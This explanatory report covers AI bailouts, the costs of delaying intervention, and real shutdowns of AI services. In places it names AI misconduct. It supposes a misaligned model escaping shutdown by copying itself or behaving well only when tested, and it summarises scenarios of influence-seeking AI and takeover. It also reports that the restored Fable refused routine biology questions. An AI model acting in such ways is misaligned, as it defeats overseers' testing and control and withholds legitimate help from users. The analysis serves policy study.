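In March 2009 President Obama's officials rejected the recovery plans of GM and Chrysler and made GM's chief executive resign. Chrysler filed for bankruptcy on 30 April and GM on 1 June. Within about six weeks of each filing, a new company financed mainly by the government bought the factories and brands worth keeping and left most of the old debts behind. The Treasury also backed the warranties on new cars, because few people will buy a car from a company that may not be there to repair it.

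| | General Motors | Chrysler |
|---|---|---|
| Old owners | Lost everything | Lost everything |
| Main lenders | Bondholders owed about $27 billion got 10 percent of the new company, and rights to buy more | Secured lenders owed $6.9 billion got $2 billion |
| Health fund for retired workers | 17.5 percent of the new company, and other securities | Most of the new company's shares, and a note |
| US Treasury | Put in about $50 billion, got back about $39 billion | Put in about $12.5 billion, got back about $11 billion |

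The two companies cost taxpayers about $12 billion in cash. Workers accepted worse terms, both companies closed factories, and Chrysler dropped 789 dealers. Some of Chrysler's lenders protested that the union's health fund did better than they did, although the lenders had the stronger legal claim.

Chrysler's rescue is a discouraging precedent for anyone lending to an AI provider. It kept the business alive, but secured lenders got only 29 cents on the dollar, whereas Continental Illinois's creditors were repaid in full in 1984. A lender who was certain of a Chrysler-style rescue would still charge a high interest rate. The government might well save an AI provider's service, then, even if its lenders never had an implicit guarantee worth much. Suppliers could also lose money, because a bankrupt company can drop contracts it no longer wants, and an AI provider would have many expensive contracts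 for computing power.

### Would a government step in?

People who expect a rescue usually point to the stock market. According to Casar's resolution, ten or fewer AI-related companies are together worth more than $27 trillion, over 80 percent of annual American output, and AI shares have produced as much as 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022. Leicht adds that a president who takes pride in share prices would fear a crash. But most of that value is in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which make large profits and could survive the loss of a customer. When internet shares collapsed after 2000, the government let hundreds of internet companies fail, and the Fed responded by cutting interest rates for everyone.

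Public help is much more likely to reach AI companies through a broad response of that kind. Cheaper credit or a lending programme open to all large companies would help an overborrowed AI provider along with other companies, and policymakers could offer either without singling out OpenAI or breaking the Dodd-Frank ban. Farhi and Tirole analysed this kind of untargeted rescue for banks.

National security is a stronger ground for a targeted rescue, because American officials want domestic companies to stay ahead of China and government departments use their models. Sacks answered that the country needs AI but not any particular company. Leicht accepts the principle but doubts it would hold in practice, because OpenAI has deals with so much of the industry that its collapse could stop investors from funding its rivals. Even then, the government could save the models and the staff without saving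 the investors. Britain did this in 1971 when Rolls-Royce, which was making the engines for Lockheed's airliner, went bankrupt. The state took over the aero-engine business, and the old shareholders lost their ownership of it.

Leicht also thinks a bust would undermine the strategic case, because people would ask why such an important technology had missed its revenue targets. This argument is less persuasive now than when he wrote it. Anthropic now has so much revenue that the public might well blame its bankruptcy, or a competitor's, on too much borrowing rather than on the technology.

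On the other hand, an AI provider has no depositors who can withdraw their money in an afternoon. Bankruptcy law stops creditors from seizing a company's assets while it reorganises, and lets the company keep trading. This should work better for a company selling access to a model than for a bank. Leicht points out that the assets would also remain useful. Much of the planned spending is on data centres that have not been built, and those already running could serve other companies, whereas a car factory is expensive to convert to another use.

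The car makers' experience weakens this argument, because the government still paid when they went bankrupt. A company in bankruptcy has to cover its running costs, and when private lenders would not finance GM's reorganisation, the Treasury put in about $30 billion. An AI provider would need new loans to keep buying computing power, probably when lenders were pulling out of the whole sector. Its customers might also leave, as car buyers would have without the warranties, so it could lose its income quickly even without a run.

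Voters are the last obstacle to a bailout. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that the Obama administration suffered for years because people thought it had rescued bankers and abandoned everyone else, and that Democrats could win a lasting majority by refusing to bail out AI companies. Leicht expects a bailout to hurt any politician who approves one, and unlike GM, OpenAI employs few people outside California.

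Public anger did not prevent the earlier rescues, though. On 29 September 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the bank bailout. The Dow Jones index fell 7 percent that day, and Congress passed a revised bill that week. The Senate also blocked loans to the car makers, who got them eight days later. A resolution against AI bailouts would make a rescue politically harder, but both of these rescues went ahead after legislators had voted against them.

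### What would reveal a guarantee

There appear to be no estimates for AI providers like those economists have made for banks, and producing one would be hard.

Suppose lenders think an AI company has a 5 percent chance of failing each year and that they would lose 40 percent of their money if it did. They need an extra 200 basis points of interest to cover the expected loss. If they also see a one-in-four chance of a full rescue when the company fails, they need only 150. The guarantee is worth 50 basis points, but a researcher who sees a bond paying an extra 150 cannot tell whether its buyers expect a rescue or just think the company is safer. If reasonable estimates of the yearly chance of failure run from 3 to 7 percent, the extra interest needed without a guarantee runs from 120 to 280 basis points. Researchers can narrow this range more easily for banks, which have long records of failure.

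OpenAI also borrows less in its own name than its spending suggests. Warren's letter describes almost $100 billion of debt that other companies took on to build data centres for it, so any savings on interest from an expected rescue might appear in the bonds of partners such as Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave. Researchers could test this with market data from November 2025. If lenders had been counting on the government, the cost of insuring the partners' debt should have fallen when Friar mentioned a backstop and risen when Sacks refused one. However, the two statements came a day apart in a week full of other news about AI finance, so their effects would be hard to isolate.

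The record cost of insuring Nvidia's debt is the clearest market signal so far, and it is evidence against an implicit guarantee. Stanciuc takes it to mean that lenders see more risk even in the sector's strongest company. This evidence is inconclusive, because Nvidia is a chip maker and its insurance might have cost even more if nobody expected a rescue. The autumn fall in share prices is even weaker evidence, because a rescue can still wipe out shareholders, as GM's did. A better sign of a guarantee would be AI companies' shares collapsing while their bonds held steady.

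Ratings and lenders' own statements would be more direct evidence of a guarantee. A rating agency could raise an AI provider's rating because it assumed government support, as some do for banks. A bond prospectus or a bank's internal credit memo could show that the lender was relying on a rescue. No such document has become public. If Leicht is right that talking about a rescue makes it less likely, lenders who expected one would have good reason to keep quiet.

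There is therefore little available evidence that lenders expect the government to pay a particular AI provider's debts. They may well expect it to support the economy if the whole AI boom collapses. That expectation would lower borrowing costs for both AI companies and most other large borrowers, so comparing the two groups' borrowing costs would not reveal it.

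## The cost of delay when a failing institution or a dangerous system is kept running

At the end of 1982, 415 American savings and loan associations were insolvent, but their regulator let them stay open because closing them looked too expensive. According to most later research, waiting cost more. Officials would face a similar choice if an AI model turned out to be dangerous after hospitals and companies had come to depend on it.

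### The savings and loan crisis

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. The mortgages also lost value. A $100,000 loan at 8 percent might be worth only $80,000, while the thrift still owed its depositors $100,000.

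A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, according to the FDIC's *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*. The federal fund that insured thrift deposits had only $6.3 billion. Many officials also thought the losses existed only on paper and would vanish when interest rates fell. The Reagan administration opposed spending cash on the problem and did not want to alarm the public by closing a lot of thrifts.

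The regulator relaxed its capital and accounting rules for thrifts. By January 1982 it had cut the equity they needed from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. A thrift that sold mortgages at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and count the unrecorded part as an asset. A healthy thrift that took over an insolvent one could record the insolvent thrift's shortfall as "goodwill" and write it off over as long as 40 years. By the end of 1983 goodwill made up two-thirds of the industry's capital under the regulator's rules. The regulator then had to wait until a thrift was insolvent even by these lenient rules before it could act.

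Meanwhile the owners had little left to lose. After its loss, the bank in the earlier example has assets of 92 and debts of 95. Suppose it makes a bet that gains 10 one time in three and loses 15 otherwise. The bet loses almost 7 on average, but the owners gain 2.3 on average, because a win leaves them with 7 and a loss costs them nothing. An insurer that covers all the debts would have lost 3 by closing the bank at once. If the bank stays open and makes the bet, the insurer loses 18 two times in three, or 12 on average.

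Congress and several states had given thrifts new freedom to invest, and the industry's assets grew by 56 percent in three years. Much of the money went into property development, where a bad loan could look good for a long time. A developer who wanted $1 million for two years might get a loan of $1.28 million, from which the thrift paid itself $280,000 in fees and interest. The thrift could report that money as income even if the project was failing.

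Insolvent thrifts also weakened sound ones by offering high interest rates to attract deposits. In Texas in 1987, even well-run lenders had to pay about half a percentage point more than lenders elsewhere.

Congress did not fund a full clean-up until 1989. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut) puts the eventual cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion. That is about six times the 1983 estimate of $25 billion, but delay does not explain the whole difference, because the estimate covered only thrifts that were insolvent on their own books. Thomson (1993), in *The Cost of Buying Time*, reports that the economist Edward Kane estimated the insurance fund's actual losses had reached $100 billion as early as 1982.

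Other studies tried to isolate the cost of waiting. Philip Bartholomew put it at $66 billion for 1,130 thrifts. Kane and Yu (1994) object in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab* that he looked only at thrifts that regulators eventually closed, ignoring any that recovered. Ramon DeGennaro and James Thomson avoided this problem by following 952 thrifts that were short of capital at the end of 1979, whatever happened to them later. Regulators had closed 362 of them by July 1992, at more than twice the projected cost of dealing with all 952 in 1980.

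George Benston and Mike Carhill disagreed, concluding from 1985 to 1989 data that forbearance had benefited taxpayers and that many troubled thrifts had not taken excessive risks. Kane and Yu used the same data but estimated the market value of each thrift's assets, and found that the cost of delay rose on average, though not every year. Of 237 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982, 68 were solvent again by 1987. Most of this research finds that delay raised the cost, but by much less than the gap between $25 billion and $153 billion.

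Waiting also seems to have made the property boom and bust worse. *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states by how much forbearance regulators showed. States with more forbearance had more lending and building at first, then larger falls in property, credit and output after 1989.

The FDIC also allowed some forbearance in the 1980s for mutual savings banks with similar interest-rate losses. Their failures cost far less. The FDIC had enough money to close the worst ones, and it limited the growth of those it left open.

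### Prompt corrective action

The 1991 law that told the FDIC to choose the cheapest resolution also tried to stop supervisors from waiting. Under *prompt corrective action*, a bank's capital ratios determine what the supervisors must do. The main thresholds, as GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets them out, were:

| Category | Capital | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | At least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
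| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | None |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Supervisors can also make it replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of all assets | Supervisors must normally close it within 90 days |

The last threshold is above zero so that a bank closes while its owners still have something to lose and before the insurer has to pay.

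Prompt corrective action, which requires US regulators to step in as a bank's capital falls, did not prevent losses to the deposit insurance fund in the 2008 crisis. Between the start of 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three capital categories. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the fund money. Relative to their assets, these failed banks cost the fund about as much as those that failed without going through the process. Only 30 of the 569 were still open and clearly healthy at the end of the period. These figures leave out any banks that raised capital early to avoid the process, an effect regulators counted among its benefits.

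Much of the trouble was that a bank's reported capital falls only when someone records its losses, which happens after the loans have gone bad. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. Supervisors had put more than 80 percent of the failed banks on a watch list, on average over a year before failure, but in many cases they took no enforcement action until the last days.

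Cole and White (2017), in *When time is not on our side*, estimated that delay in closing 433 banks between 2007 and 2014 cost as much as $18.5 billion, or 37 percent of the total cost of the closures. Their estimate relied on a stricter measure of capital, which the banks had failed 12 to 18 months before closing, according to Florida Atlantic University.

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) provides better evidence of cause and effect. Some American banks alternate between state examiners and federal ones, who are stricter, so it was partly chance which banks had a strict examiner when the crisis began. Banks under stricter supervision were more likely to be closed, and those that failed were closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. But strict supervision also reduced lending during the crisis, and Correia and colleagues accept that some temporary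 forbearance can be the best policy.

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which failed in 2023, also had strong capital measures the year before, the GAO found. *Bank Supervision* (GAO, 2024) reports that supervisors had noticed problems at both banks as early as 2018 but never issued a formal enforcement action. In 2011 the GAO had recommended triggers based on something other than capital, which regulators considered but did not adopt.

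AI models have no equivalent of a bank's capital ratio. Using a count of serious incidents to trigger intervention would have the same weakness as using a capital ratio, because the count would rise only after the model had done harm.

### When to stop a suspect model

A simple rule says to stop a model if

*p* × *H* > *C*,

where *p* is the extra chance of a catastrophe if the model keeps running, *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do, and *C* is the cost of stopping. The cost includes the work that people can't do without the model and any deaths that result.

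The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Officials initially estimate a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm. Stopping the model now would cost $80 billion, and that cost rises by $20 billion a month as more users come to rely on it. The model really is dangerous, and as evidence of this accumulates, the estimated chance of catastrophe rises by a tenth of a percentage point a month. The fallback in the last column can do three-quarters of the model's work.

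| Month | Estimated chance | Expected harm, $ billions | Cost of stopping without a fallback | Cost of stopping with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 160 | 200 | 50 |
| 12 | 2.2% | 220 | 320 | 80 |
| 24 | 3.4% | 340 | 560 | 140 |

Without a fallback, officials following the rule would stop the model at the start but leave it running from the third month on. After two years they think a catastrophe is more than three times as likely as they did at first, yet they have less reason to stop the model. With the fallback, stopping is the better choice throughout, so the officials can act on evidence of danger even though the model itself is no safer.

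A freeze on new uses would also help. If officials had frozen new uses in month 0, shutting the model down two years later would still cost $80 billion, compared with an expected harm of $340 billion. The FDIC did roughly the same thing when it limited the growth of weak savings banks.

It can still be right to wait if waiting will show whether the model is dangerous. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that it is, and a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody ever stops it, which gives the 1 percent in the table. Suppose also that there is a test, which the officials in the table did not have, that would show for certain within six months whether the model is dangerous. If a tenth of the risk falls in those six months, waiting adds about $10 billion of expected harm. It also brings a 10 percent chance of having to stop the model at the higher cost of $200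 billion, which adds $20 billion on average. The total of $30 billion is well below the $80 billion cost of stopping at once.

The provider's owners would calculate differently, because they can lose no more than the company is worth, however much harm a catastrophe does to others. If the company is worth $500 billion, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe costs them at most $5 billion on average, which may be much less than they would lose by withdrawing their main product. Like the owners of an insolvent thrift, they would leave most of the loss to other people.

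Users may not prepare either. If they can see that the regulator will back down by the third month, they have little reason to pay for a fallback.

### Formal power and practical ability

Some AI-safety researchers think people could keep the legal power to stop AI but lose the practical ability, because stopping would do too much damage. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes how this might happen. In one of its two scenarios, society hands more and more decisions to systems trained to improve what it can measure, such as profits or reported crime. The measurements improve while the things people care about get worse, and there is no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily.

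In Christiano's second scenario, some systems learn to seek influence and behave well as long as that serves them. People catch and correct the obvious cases, but the subtler ones remain. Eventually society depends so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a large cyberattack might then set off such a failure.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, focuses more on politics. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, that need shrinks. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to voters who want to restrict AI, and the companies have plenty of money to influence the rules. People could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", a phrase Chin and colleagues quote.

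According to Chin and colleagues, control requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. Dependence on a system mainly weakens the last step, because the public may not accept the consequences of intervening even when the evidence of danger is good.

The thrift crisis gives some support to the political part of the argument. In 1986 and 1987 the industry, which had allies in Congress, fought the plan to give its insurance fund enough money to close insolvent thrifts. But Congress did act in 1989, at great expense. Societies have also stopped using technologies they relied on heavily.

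### Japan's reactors and the Boeing 737 MAX

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan had 54 nuclear reactors, which supplied more than a quarter of its electricity. Eleven shut down automatically when the earthquake hit. The government asked one company to close its plant on a dangerous stretch of coast but never ordered all the reactors to stop. Japanese reactors must close for inspection about every 13 months, and after the disaster operators could not get agreement to restart them, until the last one went offline in May 2012.

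The Boeing 737 MAX had a control system that could push the plane's nose down because of one faulty sensor. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December the agency estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could follow over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the fault. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. China grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA did so two days after that.

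| | Japan's reactors | Boeing 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Time until all had stopped | Almost 14 months after the disaster | Three days after the second crash, four and a half months after the first |
| Return to service | Two reactors ran in 2012 and 2013; lasting restarts began in August 2015 | November 2020 in the United States, January 2023 in China |
| Cost | About ¥3.6 trillion ($36 billion) of extra fuel in the 2013 fiscal year | More than $18 billion for Boeing alone, by its estimate in early 2020 |
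| Substitutes | Gas, oil and coal plants; saving electricity | Older aircraft; cancelled flights |

These cases suggest that people will sometimes stop using a technology even when stopping is expensive. Japan paid for extra fuel for years after shutting down its nuclear reactors, and well under half of them have restarted. The shutdown may also have caused deaths. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, and that the resulting exposure to cold killed more people than the Fukushima accident itself.

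But both technologies had substitutes. Japan had enough gas, oil and coal plants to cover most of the gap, though the government had to order large users around Tokyo to cut their peak demand by 15 percent in the summer of 2011. Airlines had fewer than 400 MAX planes and thousands of older 737s. If the MAX's defect had come to light ten years later, after the plane had replaced most of the older 737s, grounding it would have cost far more, as in the month-24 row of the table.

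Both stops also followed a disaster everyone could see. The FAA had a forecast of further crashes in December 2018 but grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash. If the first catastrophe from an AI model is one society can't recover from, officials will have to act on a forecast to prevent it, and neither case shows that they would.

Japan's reactors stopped partly because each one had to shut down for inspection anyway, so the hard political decision was to restart it. An AI service, by contrast, normally runs until somebody decides to turn it off.

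### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

New capital can make an insolvent bank sound again. Money can pay for retraining a misaligned model, but the developer may not know what caused the fault or be able to check that it is gone. Forbearance toward a failing bank rests on a reasonable hope that interest rates will fall or a buyer will appear, whereas an improvement in an AI provider's finances would not make a dangerous model safe.

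A bank can resist closure only through its owners and managers. They may lobby politicians or hide losses, but regulators can replace them, as they did at more than 100 thrifts between 1985 and 1988. Replacing an AI company's executives would not change what its model does. If a misaligned model acted to avoid shutdown, for example by copying itself elsewhere or by behaving well whenever its developers tested it, officials would face an obstacle that no bank supervisor has faced. Officials might even lower their estimate of the danger as the model got better at passing tests. Waiting six months for a decisive test makes sense only if the model can't tell the test from ordinary use.

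## What happened when AI services were switched off

Governments have cut off AI services at least three times, in each case without first suffering a disaster like those that shut down Japan's reactors and grounded the 737 MAX. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. The Pentagon had already begun removing Claude from its own systems when the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models in June 2026. Economists have also measured what investors did during ChatGPT outages.

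| | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Claude at the Pentagon | ChatGPT in Italy | ChatGPT outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered it | US Commerce Department | President Trump and his defence secretary | Italy's data protection authority | Nobody |
| When | 12 June 2026 | 27 February 2026 | 1 April 2023 | Eight between February and August 2023 |
| Notice | A few hours at most | Six months | None | None |
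| What stayed available | Anthropic's older models and all rivals | Claude during the handover, then rivals | Rival tools, and ChatGPT through workarounds | Rival tools |
| Time to restore or replace | 14 days for selected government users of Mythos 5; 19 days until customers in general began to get Fable 5 back | A little over seven months | About four weeks | 18 minutes to four hours |
| Measured cost | No public estimate | No public estimate | Between no fall in overall output and a fall of 8.7% | About 10% less share trading |

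### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable adds safeguards to a more powerful model, Mythos, to keep ordinary customers from using Mythos's hacking skills. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order under export-control law, which restricts foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that evening, presumably because it could not check each user's nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account.

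By that account, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weakness was narrow and complained that the government was "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company was solvent and the government's concern was security, so this is the closest any government has come to shutting down a model for a safety failure.

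*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Anthropic's other models kept running, including Opus 4.8, its best model apart from the two it had withdrawn. Most customers could easily go back to whatever they had used the week before. The "hundreds of millions" were people who could use Fable, and few of them can have come to depend on it in three days.

The loudest complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Within three days, about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded in a letter that the government reverse the ban (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). They argued that the ban disarmed defenders while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2. The letter is evidence that some specialists valued the new model highly, but it did not measure what they lost. The American government also could not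 withdraw the substitute they named.

Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government let selected government organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reproduced, and Fable began to return the next day. Anthropic restored the model on its own platforms first, and customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it soon afterwards.

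Fable was slightly different when it returned. Under its agreement with the government, Anthropic blocked more cybersecurity requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. Within days, users complained that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and was more restricted in programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic acknowledged sending some routine coding work to the older model and promised to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests. A company that had tested Fable for a sensitive task in June would have had to test it again in July.

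Anthropic also maintained that Opus 4.8 and rival companies' models could find the same software flaws that had alarmed the government. If so, customers who moved to Opus 4.8 were no safer, because it had the same fault that led to Fable's withdrawal. But Opus 4.8 was a good fallback if the government was right that Fable posed a special danger. The order did not settle the question because the letter, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern.

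Nobody has published an estimate of what the suspension cost customers. Anthropic's $16.8 billion quarter began on the day Fable returned, so any damage to the company did not last.

The case is still strong evidence that a large AI company's value does not protect it from a shutdown. Officials acted even though, as Kahn reported, investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion and the company had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing that month.

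Officials may have found it easier to act against Anthropic than against another company. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military contracts, and some of the administration's technology advisers had publicly attacked the company. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, said he couldn't tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were just extreme hawks on national security. The same officials might hesitate to switch off the services of a company they had praised, or one in which the government owned shares.

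Officials may have lifted the controls because the new safeguards satisfied them or because they gave way to complaints. The first explanation is more likely, because the safeguards dealt with the kind of request that had caused the concern. But the ban lasted only nineteen days, which was too short to show whether the government would have held out against the much greater pressure of a year-long ban.

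### The Pentagon replaces Claude

The Pentagon removed Claude because of a contract dispute, not a fault in the model. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the model for all lawful purposes. On 27 February 2026, Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, barred military contractors from doing business with it and gave it six months to hand its work to another provider. Bloomberg Law's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported the order.

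Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that sorts intelligence and helps officers prioritize targets. American forces were using Maven in their campaign in Iran. McNamee, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that they would keep using Claude there until a replacement was ready.

The government called a supplier a risk to national security but kept using its model in a war. This resembled forbearance, although the officials had little reason to think the model itself was dangerous, because their dispute was over contract terms. If they had feared that Claude was giving officers false intelligence, six months would have been far too long to keep using it.

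Some users resisted the removal of Claude, and some people expected it to take a year or more. According to Scientific American, the work was slow because technicians had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified information. One specialist told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. People who had used Claude for months had also learned what mistakes it tends to make, and a new model makes different ones.

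Parts of the military moved off Claude quickly. On 20 March, an officer said the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). On 10 September, Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering, said that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The BBC's sources disagreed with officials about when Maven stopped using Claude.

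The Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether by early October, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news account of a BBC report. The article says the Pentagon finished about two months late because so many systems contained Claude. But the dates it gives, an end-of-August target and a BBC report of 5 October, put the delay at about five weeks.

By Michael's figures, the first nine-tenths of the work took a little over six months and the last tenth took up to another month, perhaps because technicians had left the hardest systems until last. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September. By then most of the work had already gone to Anthropic's competitors, and a ruling for Anthropic would not have brought it back automatically.

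Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had had no operational impact. He listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google as substitutes, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster.

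Both men had motives for saying so. Michael had publicly attacked Anthropic, and Sankar said that the freedom to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. Neither gave figures on accuracy, delays or cost. Another official complained to Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. That official blamed the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison does not fairly test Claude against its replacements. The complaint does suggest that a fallback's usefulness depends on what it can connect to as well as on the model.

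Michael said it had been a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", for a reason that does not depend on the dispute: any developer can fall behind its competitors. The Pentagon now wants several models available at once. This would make it easier to drop a provider that goes bankrupt or whose model turns out to be unsafe, as long as the military regularly uses the other models for the same tasks.

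Seven months is a useful estimate of how long a large organisation needs to switch, but other customers could be faster or slower. Most companies don't need security clearance for a new model, which could make them faster. The Pentagon, however, had the president's backing and several rich suppliers competing for its business. Few others were switching at the same time, whereas a sudden closure would send everyone to the same suppliers at once.

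### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's ChatGPT ban provides a better measure of the losses a shutdown causes, because researchers could compare Italians with people in neighbouring countries who kept their access. The Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

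Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the four after.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a method called *difference in differences*, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. If the share of programmers who produced something on a given day rose from 23 to 24 percent in Italy and from 23 to 23.4 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect of the ban would be 0.6 percentage points. The comparison works if Italian programmers would have followed the same trend as those in the other countries without the ban. They tested this by pretending that the ban had started a week earlier, and then that it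 had started in the same season of 2022, and found no effect either time.

The actual estimate was also an increase of about 0.6 percentage points, but its margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 2.1, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Since about 23 percent of programmers produced something on an average day, a fall in overall output of more than about 4 percent is unlikely.

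Programmers did become less likely to do one kind of work, closing "issues" (reported faults or tasks on a project's to-do list). The chance that a programmer closed one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points from a low average of about 1.4 percent, a drop of almost a third.

Less experienced programmers, by contrast, produced more. For two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to show any output, and other programmers accepted more of their suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been slowing these programmers down with mistakes they did not notice, and cite a test in which it got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong. They also admit that ChatGPT may just have been a distraction.

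An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), is better known for its much more alarming finding that output fell by about 50 percent for two working days and then recovered. Output here meant releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, where a release is a finished version of software that others can download. On a normal day only 2.4 percent of these programmers published a release, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. The same version found no clear fall in broader measures of output, or among programmers who listed no organisation. The 2024 paper supersedes it, so the 50 percent figure should not serve as an estimate of the harm from losing AI.

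*Beyond Code* (2025) estimated that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately after the ban. That is outside the range in the newer paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, though the two studies may have counted different work. Together, they suggest a modest loss at most.

Italians could limit the damage by switching to Claude or Google's Bard, which were new but still accessible, or to GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that uses OpenAI's technology. They could also reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, a network that hides users' locations, jumped after the ban. Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, but enough people may have used them that the true harm from losing ChatGPT was greater than the measured harm.

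Those workarounds limited the disruption because ChatGPT was still running outside Italy, so anyone willing to disguise their location could use it. When Anthropic turned Fable off worldwide, users could not get around it with a VPN. A regulator worried about a dangerous model would want a worldwide shutdown, and should expect it to disrupt users more than Italy's ban did.

The ban also came only about four months after ChatGPT's launch. Models have since become much better at programming, and companies have built them into automated processes where no one is at the keyboard to switch to another chatbot. The Italian estimates are therefore a poor guide to the effects of a similar ban now.

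### When ChatGPT broke down

An outage comes without warning and ends before most users can arrange a permanent replacement, so it resembles the first hours of an emergency shutdown more than the Pentagon's handover does.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) examines American share trading during ChatGPT outages. It identifies eight major outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting two hours on average. Trading volume was about 10 percent below its usual level, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*. Earlier research found that volume fell 3 to 7 percent on the first full day of power cuts affecting 0.5 percent of American electricity customers.

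Trading began to fall about 30 minutes after ChatGPT went down, which suggests that investors were using it to digest information and not to place orders. The effect was stronger for companies that had just published news and for those with more shares held by institutions that trade often. The outages came on different days and at different times, so regular trading patterns are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also checked the news for other services that had failed at the same time.

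This is good evidence that investors relied on ChatGPT within months of its release, but the fall in trading doesn't measure how much they lost, because an investor who waits two hours to buy a share may lose nothing. Prices also moved less during the outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer people were trading on real information. That could make prices less accurate for a while, but this is much less harmful than a hospital losing a system it uses to check prescriptions.

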